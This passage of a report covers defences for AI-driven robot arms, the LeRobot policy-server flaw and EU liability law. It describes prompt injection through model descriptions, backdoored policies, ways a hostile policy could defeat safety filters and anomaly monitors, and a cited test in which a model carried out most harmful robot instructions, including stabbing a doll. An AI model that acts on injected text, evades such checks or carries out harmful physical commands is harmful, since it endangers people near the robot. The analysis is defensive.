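The operator's answer doesn't pass through the language model, so injected text can't forge it by adding "approved" to the command. This is a good design, but the operator approves only the instruction, such as "pick up the cube". If the policy has a backdoor, the operator won't know until the arm moves. The rate limits mainly prevent a flood of requests, but a single bad command can be enough to injure someone.

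Approval also covers only commands sent through the agent's tool. Malware with a stolen certificate could presumably send messages to the arms directly, without approval. The access list would block those messages, but it would not stop an agent that is allowed to command the arms and has read a malicious description, so the workshop needs both approval and the access list.

### Speed and force limits outside the policy

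If all these barriers fail, the policy may command a dangerous movement, and something other than the policy has to refuse it. The simplest protection is a fixed limit on speed. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains how a limit on contact force leads to a speed limit. For a brief collision, the usual approximation is

F = v × √(μk), where μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

v is the speed of impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. Suppose a hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the arm has an effective mass of 3 kg, and the force must stay below 140 newtons. Then μ is 0.5 kg and the arm must stay below about 0.72 metres per second. These values are illustrative, and the owner still has to test the real contact force. The calculation also assumes blunt contact, so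 it does not apply if the gripper holds a knife.

A slow policy is a poor substitute for such a limit. SmolVLA took 2 seconds per calculation on an old laptop, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover 3.2 metres.

A safety filter can also keep the arm away from particular objects. It receives each command from the policy and makes the smallest change that satisfies a safety rule. One common kind, the control barrier function, uses the rule

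dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where h is the distance to the obstacle. The arm may therefore approach no faster than α times the remaining distance. With α at 10 per second, it may approach at 1 metre per second from 10 centimetres away, but at only 10 centimetres per second from 1 centimetre away.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested a filter of this kind with the π0.5 policy. A camera system tracked a moving object that the arm was supposed to avoid, and the filter kept the gripper, wrist and forearm away from it.

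| Test | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, object disturbed | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Simulation, task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Simulation, task completed without disturbing the object | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Real SO-101, arm touched the object | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs |
| Real SO-101, task completed | 13 of 16 runs | 11 of 16 runs |

The real-arm test is small, but a difference as large as 11 to 3 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The filter also runs quickly, taking at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps on a laptop processor, compared with about 177 milliseconds for each call to the policy.

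The filter sometimes prevents the arm from finishing. In tests with stationary objects, the arm avoided the object but failed the task in 1.5% of runs without the filter and 21.9% with a version of it. Many of these additional failures would otherwise have been collisions. One explanation, from *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), is that the corrections push the robot into situations missing from its training data, where the policy becomes unreliable. In *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried guiding the arm around the obstacle and back to its original path. Safe completion rose only from 47.2% to 49.7%, about eight extra runs in 320, which could easily be due to chance.

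### Filters against a hostile policy

Researchers built these filters for policies that make mistakes, and a malicious one is harder to contain. When no movement satisfies the rule, Agarwal's software carries out the policy's original command. A malicious policy might be able to steer the arm into a position where this happens, so the owner should change the software to stop the arm instead.

The filter can also protect the wrong object. Agarwal used Qwen3-VL to name the hazard, and in six of 624 runs it gave the same wrong name, so the filter guarded something else. If the owner's policy was also built from Qwen3-VL, the policy and the filter could both misread the same scene. A person can avoid this by naming the hazard or marking a fixed zone that the arm may not enter.

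*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that treats the object the policy's own network is attending to as the target and everything else as an obstacle. In simulation with moving obstacles, it cut the average collision rate from 76% to 27% while task success stayed at about 69%. The filter also stops the robot when it finds no safe movement. But a policy with a backdoor could aim at the wrong object, and the filter would then not protect that object.

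*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that safety filters worked less reliably with camera images than with exact object positions, and that collision rates stayed high on two tasks when the filter had only images. Limits on joint range, speed and force are a better foundation for protecting against a compromised component, because false images can't affect them.

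Agarwal's filter ran on the same computer as the policy, where malware with sufficient rights could switch it off. The owner should enforce the basic limits on the robot itself, in the motor controller or a separate safety controller whose settings the main computer cannot change. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), moving the learned decisions to a faster computer cut their typical delay from 590 to 165 milliseconds, but 0.4% of them timed out. The safety check ran on board in 14 milliseconds and didn't depend on the connection to the faster computer.

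Anthropic is previewing the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way to describe such limits. Its drivers give an AI agent a file listing a device's characteristics and the safety limits that will be enforced. Hugging Face is adding support for the standard to LeRobot, and Universal Robots plans to support it. Anthropic and its partners are still building the safety evaluations. The owner will need to test whether the device rejects commands that exceed the listed limits.

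### The emergency stop

The Strands mesh has a command that stops the whole fleet, but it travels over the network, and a compromised computer could block or ignore it. When an AI agent requests it, the command must also wait for human approval. Each arm therefore needs a physical button that works without the main computer. On an SO-101, the button can cut power to the motors. The arm may then drop whatever it is holding, so the owner should test the button with a load in the gripper.

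An emergency stop on a Universal Robots arm brings the arm to a controlled halt and then removes power, according to the company. A humanoid can't simply lose power, because it would fall on whatever is beside it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes certified equipment around the robot that detects a person and sends the stop signal. The robot's own response is the weakest part of this system, because the balancing software has to keep working during the stop. If that software is compromised, the emergency stop button may not help, and people need to stay far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

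The owner can test the barriers with the arms at low speed and nobody within reach:

| Test | Result if the barrier works |
|---|---|
| Try to open the motor port from the camera program's account | The operating system refuses |
| Use arm 4's certificate to read arm 5's camera and request its status | Both attempts fail |
| Put a harmless command in a test model's description and have the agent read it | No arm moves without an operator's approval |
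| Send a command slightly above the speed limit, bypassing the policy | The arm stays below the limit |
| Cover the safety filter's camera | The arm stops |
| Freeze the main computer while the arm is moving, then press the button | The arm stops |

### Harm within the limits

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports that the standard safety checks in the control software it examined only restrict movements that are too fast or out of bounds, so they wouldn't stop an arm from stabbing someone slowly within those bounds. In the paper's RoboHarm test, GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot and received 100 harmful instructions. It refused two and carried out 60%, including 17 of 20 attempts to stab a baby doll.

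The study adds a check before the robot first moves, in which the model is shown the camera images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. This could stop a harmful request from a user, but it is much weaker against a compromised model because it relies on that model's own answer. It also would not catch a backdoor behind an innocent request such as "pick up the red cube". *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous action.

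Monitors that look for unusual behaviour have a related gap. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* points out that they mainly detect departures from expected execution, so they don't cover inputs that an attacker has designed to look normal. A policy can make exactly the same movements whether it puts the right or the wrong medicine in a box.

The remaining protection is to restrict what the robot can reach and how people use its work. The owner of the SO-101 can keep knives off the table and people out of the arm's range while it runs. If the arm packs medicine, a pharmacist should check the box before it goes to a patient.

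## Disclosing and repairing a flaw in a shared toolkit

Firewalls and speed limits give a robot's owner time, but they don't remove the flaw. The maintainers of the shared component have to correct it, and every owner then has to install the correction. The flaw in LeRobot's policy server shows how long even the maintainers' part can take.

### A server that ran what it received

LeRobot can split a policy's work between two programs. As Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* explains, a robot client on the computer attached to the arm sends camera images and joint positions to a policy server, which returns the next movements.

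The two programs exchanged pickle data, which can run code as it loads. The connection had no encryption, and neither side had to prove its identity. Anyone who could reach the server's port could therefore run programs on the server, and a hostile server could run code on the robot's computer. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official entry in the CVE catalogue, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-25874, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

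That score does not account for effects on the robot or people near it. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the score, rated the effects on the vulnerable program as high and those on connected systems as none, and left the optional field for human safety undefined. A robot arm that takes its movements from the server is a connected system, and a person may be standing next to the arm.

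The score also assumes that the attacker can reach the server, which depends on how the owner starts it. The official guide, Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference*, starts the server at 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. An owner who wants to run the policy on a separate, more powerful computer has to change this address. The guide presents this as a normal use and gives no security warning. The documentation for a similar policy server in Ray, a toolkit for distributed machine learning, does warn that anyone who can communicate with the server can run code on the machine.

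LeRobot's developers had an earlier chance to catch the problem. Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck, who found the flaw, pointed to comments in the code that silenced an automatic checker's warnings about pickle (The Hacker News, 2026). Lobstein also noted the irony of LeRobot using pickle when Hugging Face had created safetensors because pickle is dangerous.

### From the first report to version 0.6.0

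Lobstein was not the first to report the flaw, and it was not LeRobot's first problem with missing authentication.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A CVE entry describes missing authentication in LeRobot's code for controlling LeKiwi, a small mobile robot |
| December 2025 | A researcher using the name chenpinji reports the policy-server flaw |
| January 2026 | The LeRobot team acknowledges the risk |
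| 27 February 2026 | The flaw becomes public, according to its CVE entry |
| 23 April 2026 | VulnCheck publishes the CVE entry |
| 7 July 2026 | Hugging Face announces version 0.6.0, the release for which the team had planned a fix |

The earlier flaw was less serious, with a severity score of 5.3, because an attacker had to be on the local network. The people who disclosed it contacted the vendor early and got no response, according to *CVE-2025-10772* (2025), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency.

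The team told chenpinji that this part of the code was experimental and needed an almost complete rewrite. Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, explained that the project had mainly been a research tool, so "deployment security hasn't been a strong focus until now". That is reasonable for a prototype, but companies were already building on the toolkit. Trossen Robotics' *Async Inference* recommends the policy server to customers who run slow VLAs on the company's arms, and accepts LeRobot 0.5.1, an affected version. Its example runs both programs on one computer, which limits the exposure.

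At least 188 days passed between the first report and version 0.6.0, including 75 after the CVE entry. That entry linked to exploit code and a proposed fix, so the details were available to attackers for over two months before the planned release.

It is unclear whether 0.6.0 contains the fix. Hugging Face doesn't mention the flaw in its announcement. The entry of the same title in OSV (2026), a database of open-source flaws, lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version and still named no fixed version after an update on 16 July. The change history at NVD (2026), the US government's flaw database, shows that VulnCheck added the 0.5.1 limit on 23 April, before 0.6.0 existed, so the limit doesn't show that anyone has checked 0.6.0. A scanner that only compares version numbers would still treat 0.6.0 as safe.

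An owner can find out whether a robot has the flaw by reading the installed code. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-25874* describes the proposed fix, which removes pickle from two files, policy_server.py and robot_client.py. The fix sends arrays of numbers as safetensors and everything else as JSON, a plain-text data format, and checks that each message has the expected type. If either file still calls pickle.loads on data from the network, the robot has the flaw. If neither does, the owner should still check what replaced it, because the team may have chosen a different design in its rewrite.

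SecureLayer7 mentions no authentication or encryption in the proposed fix. The client tells the server which policy to load, so a stranger who reached a repaired server could presumably still make it load the wrong policy. A fake server could also send its own movement commands to the arm. Owners should therefore keep the server off open networks even after the repair.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used the flaw in an attack. On 24 April, CISA recorded only a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the attack. Radical Notion's *Hugging Face LeRobot Vulnerabilities* shows no LeRobot flaws as being in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25874* gives the flaw an EPSS score of 0.2%, which is the estimated chance of exploitation within 30 days. These findings are mildly reassuring, but a hobbyist's laptop or a university's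 shared graphics server may not keep the records that would reveal an intruder.

### What a disclosure policy adds

Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (REP 2006) asks researchers to email vulnerability reports to a private list of security officers. The officers normally reply within two business days, assess the risk and, where applicable, give an expected date for the fix. They may involve a neutral organisation such as CERT/CC, which coordinates disclosures among many vendors. They may also depart from the usual release process to get a fix out.

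Under the policy, reporters should keep the flaw private until a fix is out or at least 90 days have passed. For a report made in December 2025, the 90 days would have ended in March 2026. The time limit puts pressure on maintainers to release a fix, but publishing before a fix exists helps attackers. The LeRobot case supports having a limit, because two researchers independently found the same flaw within months of each other, and an attacker could have found it too.

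Open Robotics promises not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith and follow the policy. The promise doesn't cover tests on a working robot without its owner's consent, because they could injure someone. The policy covers only the ROS 2 Common Packages, a defined core set. For a flaw in another company's driver, the ROS Security Working Group may help find the right contact, but the policy can't require that company to respond.

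The policy doesn't guarantee a fix either, and owners of robots with old ROS versions may prefer to pay for one. Canonical's *Security vulnerability audits in ROS ESM* describes such a service, sold as part of the Ubuntu Pro subscription. Canonical fixes reported critical flaws in as little as 24 hours and also looks for flaws itself. One of its tools is Bandit, the kind of checker that LeRobot's developers silenced with comments in their code. Engineers confirm critical findings with working tests, then check that each fix doesn't break the packages that depend on it.

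Canonical's 24-hour figure is its best case, not an average. The service covers ROS packages, so a robot that gets LeRobot from PyPI would still depend on Hugging Face for fixes to LeRobot. A subscription makes most sense for a company whose robots will stay in use long after the free updates for their ROS version end.

### The steps from report to repaired robot

Maintainers and owners each have work at every stage:

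| Stage | Maintainers | Robot owners |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Publish a security contact and reply within days | Report a suspected flaw privately, with the version and the steps that reproduce it |
| Triage | Reproduce the flaw and find which versions have it | Search every robot's manifest, then check whether the faulty part is running and who can reach it |
| Interim protection | Publish a workaround if the flaw becomes public before the fix | Close the port, disconnect the robot or stop using the feature |
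| Fix | Remove the cause and release the repair separately from new features | Test it on one robot, with the motors at low speed |
| Advisory | Name the exact package, the affected versions and the first fixed version | Check that the advisory applies to the installed package |
| Fleet update | Repair older versions that people still need | Update a few robots first and keep a way back |
| Check | Search the rest of the code for the same mistake | Confirm the running version on every robot and repeat the test |

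The best interim protection against the LeRobot flaw is to run the client and server on one computer and keep the address at 127.0.0.1. If the policy needs a separate computer, an encrypted tunnel that requires a key at both ends can carry the connection. A firewall rule that admits only the robot is weaker, because malware on the robot could still attack the server. The owner can check the result without exploit code by trying to connect to the port from a third computer, which should fail.

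The advisory stage also went poorly for LeRobot. GCVE's *GHSA-F7VJ-73PM-M822* (2026) reproduces GitHub's advisory as of 23 April, when GitHub had not reviewed it and it listed no affected packages. OSV lists affected LeRobot versions, but ties them to the source code on GitHub, not to the PyPI package that most owners install. A tool that searches either entry for the package's name could miss the flaw, so owners shouldn't rely on automatic alerts alone.

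Releasing the fix separately matters because owners have to retest everything that changes with it. Version 0.6.0 combines the fix with breaking changes and a different range of supported PyTorch versions. Owners who still need GR00T N1.5 have to stay on 0.5.1, which has the server flaw. A 0.5.2 release with only the new message format would have let them repair the server and keep their policy.

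### Why a released fix is not a repaired fleet

The 358-day figure that Kumari cites is a half-life for flaws in third-party components. If companies keep fixing them at a steady rate, the share still open after t days is

2^(−t/358)

| Time since the flaw became known | Share still open |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 94% |
| 90 days | 84% |
| 1 year | 49% |
| 2 years | 24% |

These numbers illustrate the problem but don't predict what will happen to LeRobot. The half-life comes from a study of business software, and companies probably fix severe flaws sooner than minor ones. A second study cited by Kumari found that serious flaws in applications and their interfaces took an average of 54.81 days to fix. The two figures are hard to compare, partly because an average time to fix usually leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

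A company with one type of robot and a current manifest could do much better than either figure. But besides the package on each robot, it also has to update its lock file and the container images it built in May, which still contain LeRobot 0.5.1. Reinstalling a robot from either brings the flaw back. A robot in storage misses the update and may go back into service months later, still flawed.

Repeated work adds to the delay. IBM and Red Hat, in a report Kumari describes, modeled the work needed to fix a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a Java tool. They estimated that if the flaw affected 285,000 applications and each owner fixed it separately, the fixes would take 5.7 million engineering hours, or 20 hours per application. For robots, the 20 hours would apply to each configuration, since identical arms can share one tested update. A company with ten arms in ten different configurations would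 have to do the work ten times.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI models have made flaws much easier to find, but maintainers still do much of the repair work. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reported that Anthropic had used one of its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produced 23,019 findings, and Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of the flaws, about 6%.

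In June, only 27 of the 1,611 entries in Anthropic's public ledger showed any details. Keeping the other entries private protects users until a fix exists, but it also prevents robot owners from checking their manifests to see how much of this backlog affects them.

AI also shortens the time owners have to update their robots after a flaw becomes public. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each. A fleet that takes 90 days to update is exposed to attackers with such a model for nearly all of that time.

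Maintainers have to read every report, including the mistaken ones. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that security reports had doubled in a year. Kumari cites a 2024 Tidelift survey in which 60% of maintainers had quit or considered quitting. The survey also found that paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow important security practices, though this doesn't prove that the pay was the reason. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million from AI and technology companies to help maintainers sort and fix reports. Money alone probably isn't enough, since LeRobot's planned fix took more than six months even with a company behind the project.

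### Recalling a base model

A base model is harder to repair than code, because every policy trained from it has its own copy of the weights.

Suppose Alibaba finds that Qwen3-VL really does confuse red cubes with red cups under yellow light, and publishes corrected versions of the model. Somebody would first have to find the policies built from the old versions, and fewer than a third of the models on Hugging Face declare a base model. The repair would then differ for each one:

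| Component | What the repair takes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | Load the corrected Qwen3-VL and recheck the scores | The robot's owner |
| Robometer | Repeat its training, which used over a million robot movement sequences | Its developers |
| VLA-JEPA | Repeat its robot training from the corrected model | Its developers |
| GR00T N1.7 | Correct Cosmos-Reason2-2B first, then retrain the policy | NVIDIA |
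| An owner's policy, fine-tuned from VLA-JEPA | Wait for a corrected VLA-JEPA, then repeat the fine-tuning and all the tests | The robot's owner |

The owner in the last row depends on everyone earlier in the chain. If a chain has three publishers and each has a 50% chance of retraining its model, the correction can reach only one in eight policies at the end of such chains. The owner also needs the original recordings and training settings, which is another reason to keep them in the manifest.

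An adapter is separate from the base model, so its owner could load it on the corrected version, but the combination would need the same tests as any other untested one. If the correction changes the base weights from W to W + D, the robot would run W + D + BA, where BA is the adapter. The owner trained BA to work with W alone, so the new combination may move the arm differently.

The owner of a fully fine-tuned policy could try a similar shortcut by adding D to the policy's weights. This takes minutes and needs no recordings, but it seems unlikely to work, since policies merged by standard methods never succeeded in the *MergeVLA* tests. The correction might fix the confusion about cups but ruin the grasp.

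Retraining can also create new faults, so the corrected policy needs a full acceptance test, not just a check that it can tell a cube from a cup. Until it passes, the owner can replace the yellow lamp, keep red cups off the table or go back to an older policy from a different model family. If the confusion could hurt someone, as mixing up medicine boxes might, the robot should stop doing that task until the new policy passes.

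## Deciding who is responsible for shared components

A robot's owner may wait indefinitely for a corrected base model, because a publisher who gives a model away usually has no duty to retrain it. Much of the other work on shared components has the same problem, in that one party understands the fault, another could pay to fix it, and a third is legally responsible.

### Who knows, who can pay and who must act

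A shared component has an author, a foundation that supports it and a hub that hosts it. Three other parties deal with the finished robot. The manufacturer sells it under its own name, the integrator builds it into a working system for a customer, and the operator runs it. The table covers a robot that is built on someone else's free components and sold in the European Union.

| Duty | Who knows most | Who can best pay | Who must do it under the EU's main cybersecurity law | What is missing |
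|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a component | Its author | Large manufacturers and AI companies | The robot's manufacturer | A small manufacturer can't inspect a base model's training |
| Documenting it | Its author | The same companies | The manufacturer, for the finished robot | Facts the author never recorded |
| Reporting an attack | Often the operator, who sees it first | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, and to some extent a foundation | A duty on the operator to tell the manufacturer |
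| Repairing a fault | The maintainers, or the base model's publisher | Large manufacturers and AI companies | The manufacturer | The data and computers to retrain a base model |
| Warning users | The manufacturer for its customers, the hub for downloads | Both | The manufacturer | Anyone to warn people who downloaded the part themselves |

A company that trains its own base model and sells its own robots can have the knowledge, the money and the legal duty to check and repair the model. When a small manufacturer uses a model from a developer it has no relationship with, nobody has all three.

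### What the law asks of manufacturers

The main law is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, so it applies to nearly every commercial robot. Medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment have separate rules. The act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027.

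An integrator who assembles components into a new product for sale is also a manufacturer, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026. Each robot sold from December 2027 has to comply with the Act, even if it was designed earlier. A robot sold before then is exempt from most duties unless someone substantially modifies it after that date.

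Manufacturers must take care that other people's components don't compromise the robot's security, even if the components are free. The act suggests four ways to check a component and asks for at least one of them:

- Look for the CE marking, with which a manufacturer declares that its product meets EU rules.
- Look at the component's history of security updates.
- Search public databases of known flaws.
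- Run additional security tests.

Most free components will have no CE marking, and a database search would not flag a policy with an undiscovered backdoor. Only the tests might find it. A manufacturer could therefore pick the easiest check and learn very little. But under the act, the level of care also depends on the risk, so an authority could reasonably expect more for a model that moves an arm than for one that names files.

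A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. If this duty had applied in 2026, a company selling robots with LeRobot's vulnerable policy server could not have just waited for version 0.6.0. This is probably the act's most useful rule for shared components, because one company's fix can reach everyone who uses the component. The rule works less well for models, because the manufacturer only has to share "the relevant code or documentation", which may not include retrained weights or new recordings.

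The manufacturer must also handle flaws for at least five years, or for the robot's expected life if that is shorter. A robot sold in December 2027 would normally need security fixes until December 2032. LeRobot went from version 0.6.0 to 0.7.0 in about four months, so a manufacturer must be ready to maintain an old version itself. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

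Technical standards will supply the detail, and a company that follows an official one is presumed to comply. The Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* reports that 17 draft standards for particular product types are out for public comment. Most robots probably fall outside those types. The minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026) describe plans for a second set of standards to fill such gaps. Industrial robots also have their own safety standard, ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements.

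### Foundations, volunteers and hubs

The act gives lighter duties to an open-source software steward, an organisation that provides sustained support for free software meant for commercial use but doesn't sell it. The Open Source Robotics Foundation probably qualifies for its work on ROS 2. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software it helps to develop. The European Commission confirms that stewards cannot be fined for breaking these rules. Rybczynska points out in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) that nobody had formally defined this role before, so many questions about it remain open.

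People who contribute code to a project they don't control have no duties under the act. According to Orrick, individuals who give away their own software also have none. In *OSS and the CRA*, Bursell (2025) tells open-source developers that they may well be neither manufacturers nor stewards.

However, a company that gives software away can still count as a manufacturer if it does so to make money from something else. NVIDIA publishes GR00T for free and sells the chips that run it, and it's unclear whether that makes it a manufacturer. If it does, NVIDIA could owe GR00T's users a manufacturer's full duties, including years of security fixes.

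Hosting a component doesn't by itself make a hub responsible for it. Hugging Face would therefore have few duties under the act for a robot policy that someone else uploads, but it may be a steward for LeRobot, which it maintains. Liability for injuries is a separate matter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that commercial hosts and companies that sell fine-tuning could be liable for foreseeable harm from models without adequate safeguards.

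These exemptions address an early objection to the law. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* recounts critics' warnings that the first draft could deter developers from releasing their work. The objection was fair, since a volunteer can't take on a manufacturer's legal risk. But exempting a component's author leaves more of the work to the manufacturer, who often knows much less about the component.

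### Reporting since September 2026

The reporting duties began early, on 11 September 2026, and also cover robots already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident. The manufacturer sends all of these through one online platform to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

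A flaw counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it on someone's system without permission. The LeRobot server flaw would not have triggered this duty, because there is no public evidence of such an attack.

Malicious packages are more likely to trigger the reporting requirement. An incident counts as severe if it could lead to malicious code running in a product or on a user's network. A robot manufacturer that discovered October's malicious LiteLLM release in its products would probably have had to report it within a day. That release was on PyPI for less than two hours, so a 24-hour warning is too slow to stop this kind of attack from spreading. The warning mainly helps other companies find machines already affected.

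The starting date for stewards is less clear. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that "all entities" must now report. But the act brings forward only the reporting duties in Article 14, which is addressed to manufacturers. Stewards' duty to report comes from Article 24, which, like the article on fines, applies from December 2027. On this reading, foundations have another year before they must report, though they can report voluntarily before then.

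### Whether weights and adapters count as components

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a component as software or hardware meant for integration into a larger system, and software as something that "consists of computer code". A safetensors file holds only numbers, so it's doubtful that the file alone is software. *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, from the law firm BCLP, reads the definition as covering all code that lets someone give orders to a computer. That clearly includes a simulation environment's env.py file but may not include a policy's weights. *AI in every product*, from the law firm CMS, takes a broader view, treating an open model as a third-party component and a company that sells a product containing one as a manufacturer.

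Whether model weights count as software matters little to a robot's manufacturer, who has to secure the whole robot either way. It matters more to publishers. If weights aren't software, someone who publishes only weights may have no duties. The weights could also be left out of the mandatory bill of materials, which covers components in the product's "software elements". If weights are software, a model published without its source code, or under a licence that restricts its use, may not qualify as open source and could lose the lighter treatment.

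An adapter raises a different problem because it can change a robot after it is sold. CMS calls fine-tuning a strong indicator of a substantial modification, which can make whoever carries it out a manufacturer. But under Article 22, they become one only if they also put the modified product on the market. A dealer who adds an adapter and resells the arms may take on a manufacturer's duties, at least for the part that changed. A warehouse operator that fine-tunes its own arm for its own use does not, even though it may be the only party that knows about the change.

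The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, aims to prevent injuries. Its rules on protection against corruption require manufacturers to identify the software and data a machine needs to meet its safety requirements, and to protect them from accidental or deliberate changes. The machine must also keep evidence of interference with its software. Because the rules cover data as well as software, they would apply to a network's weights if the robot's safety depends on them. This gives manufacturers another reason to put speed and force limits in a separate controller, since a small fixed program is much easier to protect and check than a large network. IBF Solutions warns that complying with either regulation doesn't automatically satisfy the other.

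Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the AI Act applies to models and systems even if they have no network connection. The act's cybersecurity article comes closest to naming the attacks on robot policies, listing poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for them. The Open Source Initiative gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A robot manufacturer should check in the amended act whether its machine falls into either group.

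A base model such as Qwen3-VL may also come under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose a systemic risk. One exempted duty is to give documentation to companies that build on the model. The exemption spares small publishers some work but removes a source of information that a robot builder needs to trace inherited faults.

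| EU law | When it applies | Base-model weights | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting: 11 September 2026. Most other duties: 11 December 2027 | Covered within a robot, disputed on their own | Covered within a robot, and possibly a substantial modification |
| Machinery Regulation | January 2027 | Covered if safety depends on them | The same |
| AI Act | General-purpose models: 2 August 2025. High-risk systems: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Covered if the model is general-purpose or part of a high-risk system | Probably treated as part of the model or robot they change |
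| Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Covered within a commercial robot | The same |

The last law in the table determines who pays after an injury. A manufacturer is liable for an unsafe product even if it wasn't careless, and a missing security update can make a product unsafe. The directive exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity, but not a company that builds the software into a robot it sells.

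### Restrictions by country of origin

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record describes their report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The recommendation is not law, and its effect on robots would depend on which models count as Chinese.

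GR00T N1.7 is an awkward case because NVIDIA is an American company but the model descends from Qwen3-VL. If the rule depended only on the publisher's nationality, contractors could keep using GR00T, although a backdoor in the original Qwen weights might have survived NVIDIA's training. If it depended on ancestry, contractors would have to stop using GR00T and show where every other model came from, which many publishers don't declare. A still broader rule could cover robot policies trained on recordings labelled by a Qwen model, but that would be almost impossible to check.

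Where lawmakers should draw the line depends on the danger they want to prevent. If they fear planted behaviour, a model's ancestry matters, but so does testing, because an attacker in any country can poison a model. If they fear losing access to a supplier, a contractor can keep using a local copy of the weights but won't receive corrections. If they fear that a robot will send data to China, restricting the weights won't prevent that, because the network connection would be opened by the code around a safetensors file, not by the file itself.

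*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to open models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect, and quotes a warning that distribution controls have limited effect when anyone can copy software. This is a strong objection to a general ban but a weaker one to a purchasing rule, because a government can require a contractor to prove what it has installed.

European governments could adopt similar restrictions. The Cyber Resilience Act stops them from adding their own cybersecurity conditions for selling a product, but lets them restrict suppliers for non-technical reasons. They can also set stricter requirements for products they buy themselves.

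Since September 2021, China has required companies that provide network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days, and to immediately tell the maker of any faulty component they use. Reports to the ministry are due even if nobody has exploited the flaw, unlike the EU's mandatory reports. The Chinese government may therefore learn of a flaw in a shared component before most robot owners do, and before anyone has fixed it.

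### Proposals and objections

Of the proposals, paying maintainers would burden volunteers least. The minutes of the Commission's expert group describe a planned Open Source Maintenance Instrument in the next long-term EU budget. The wider strategy lists cloud services, AI, internet technologies, cybersecurity and semiconductors as priorities, but not robotics, so ROS 2 might have to compete for funding as general infrastructure.

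Companies could also share the cost of checking. The Cyber Resilience Act allows for voluntary security attestations of open-source software, which a manufacturer, a user or a public authority can pay for. Suppose 50 manufacturers each spend 40 hours checking the same LeRobot release, for a total of 2,000 hours. A single 400-hour review would be much deeper and take a fifth of the labour. But it would cover only one version, so someone would have to pay again after a major update. If customers came to expect attestations, projects with rich sponsors would also have an advantage over equally good ones run by volunteers.

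The act already requires manufacturers to produce bills of materials. The Commission told its experts that these lists are only for handling vulnerabilities, but the act also lets authorities collect them across a category of products to study what the EU depends on. Such a study could reveal shared failure points that no single manufacturer can see. If companies list their code but not their model weights, the study would include PyTorch but miss Qwen3-VL. Manufacturers may object that a combined list would help attackers choose a target, which is why the act requires authorities to anonymise and combine the results before passing them on.

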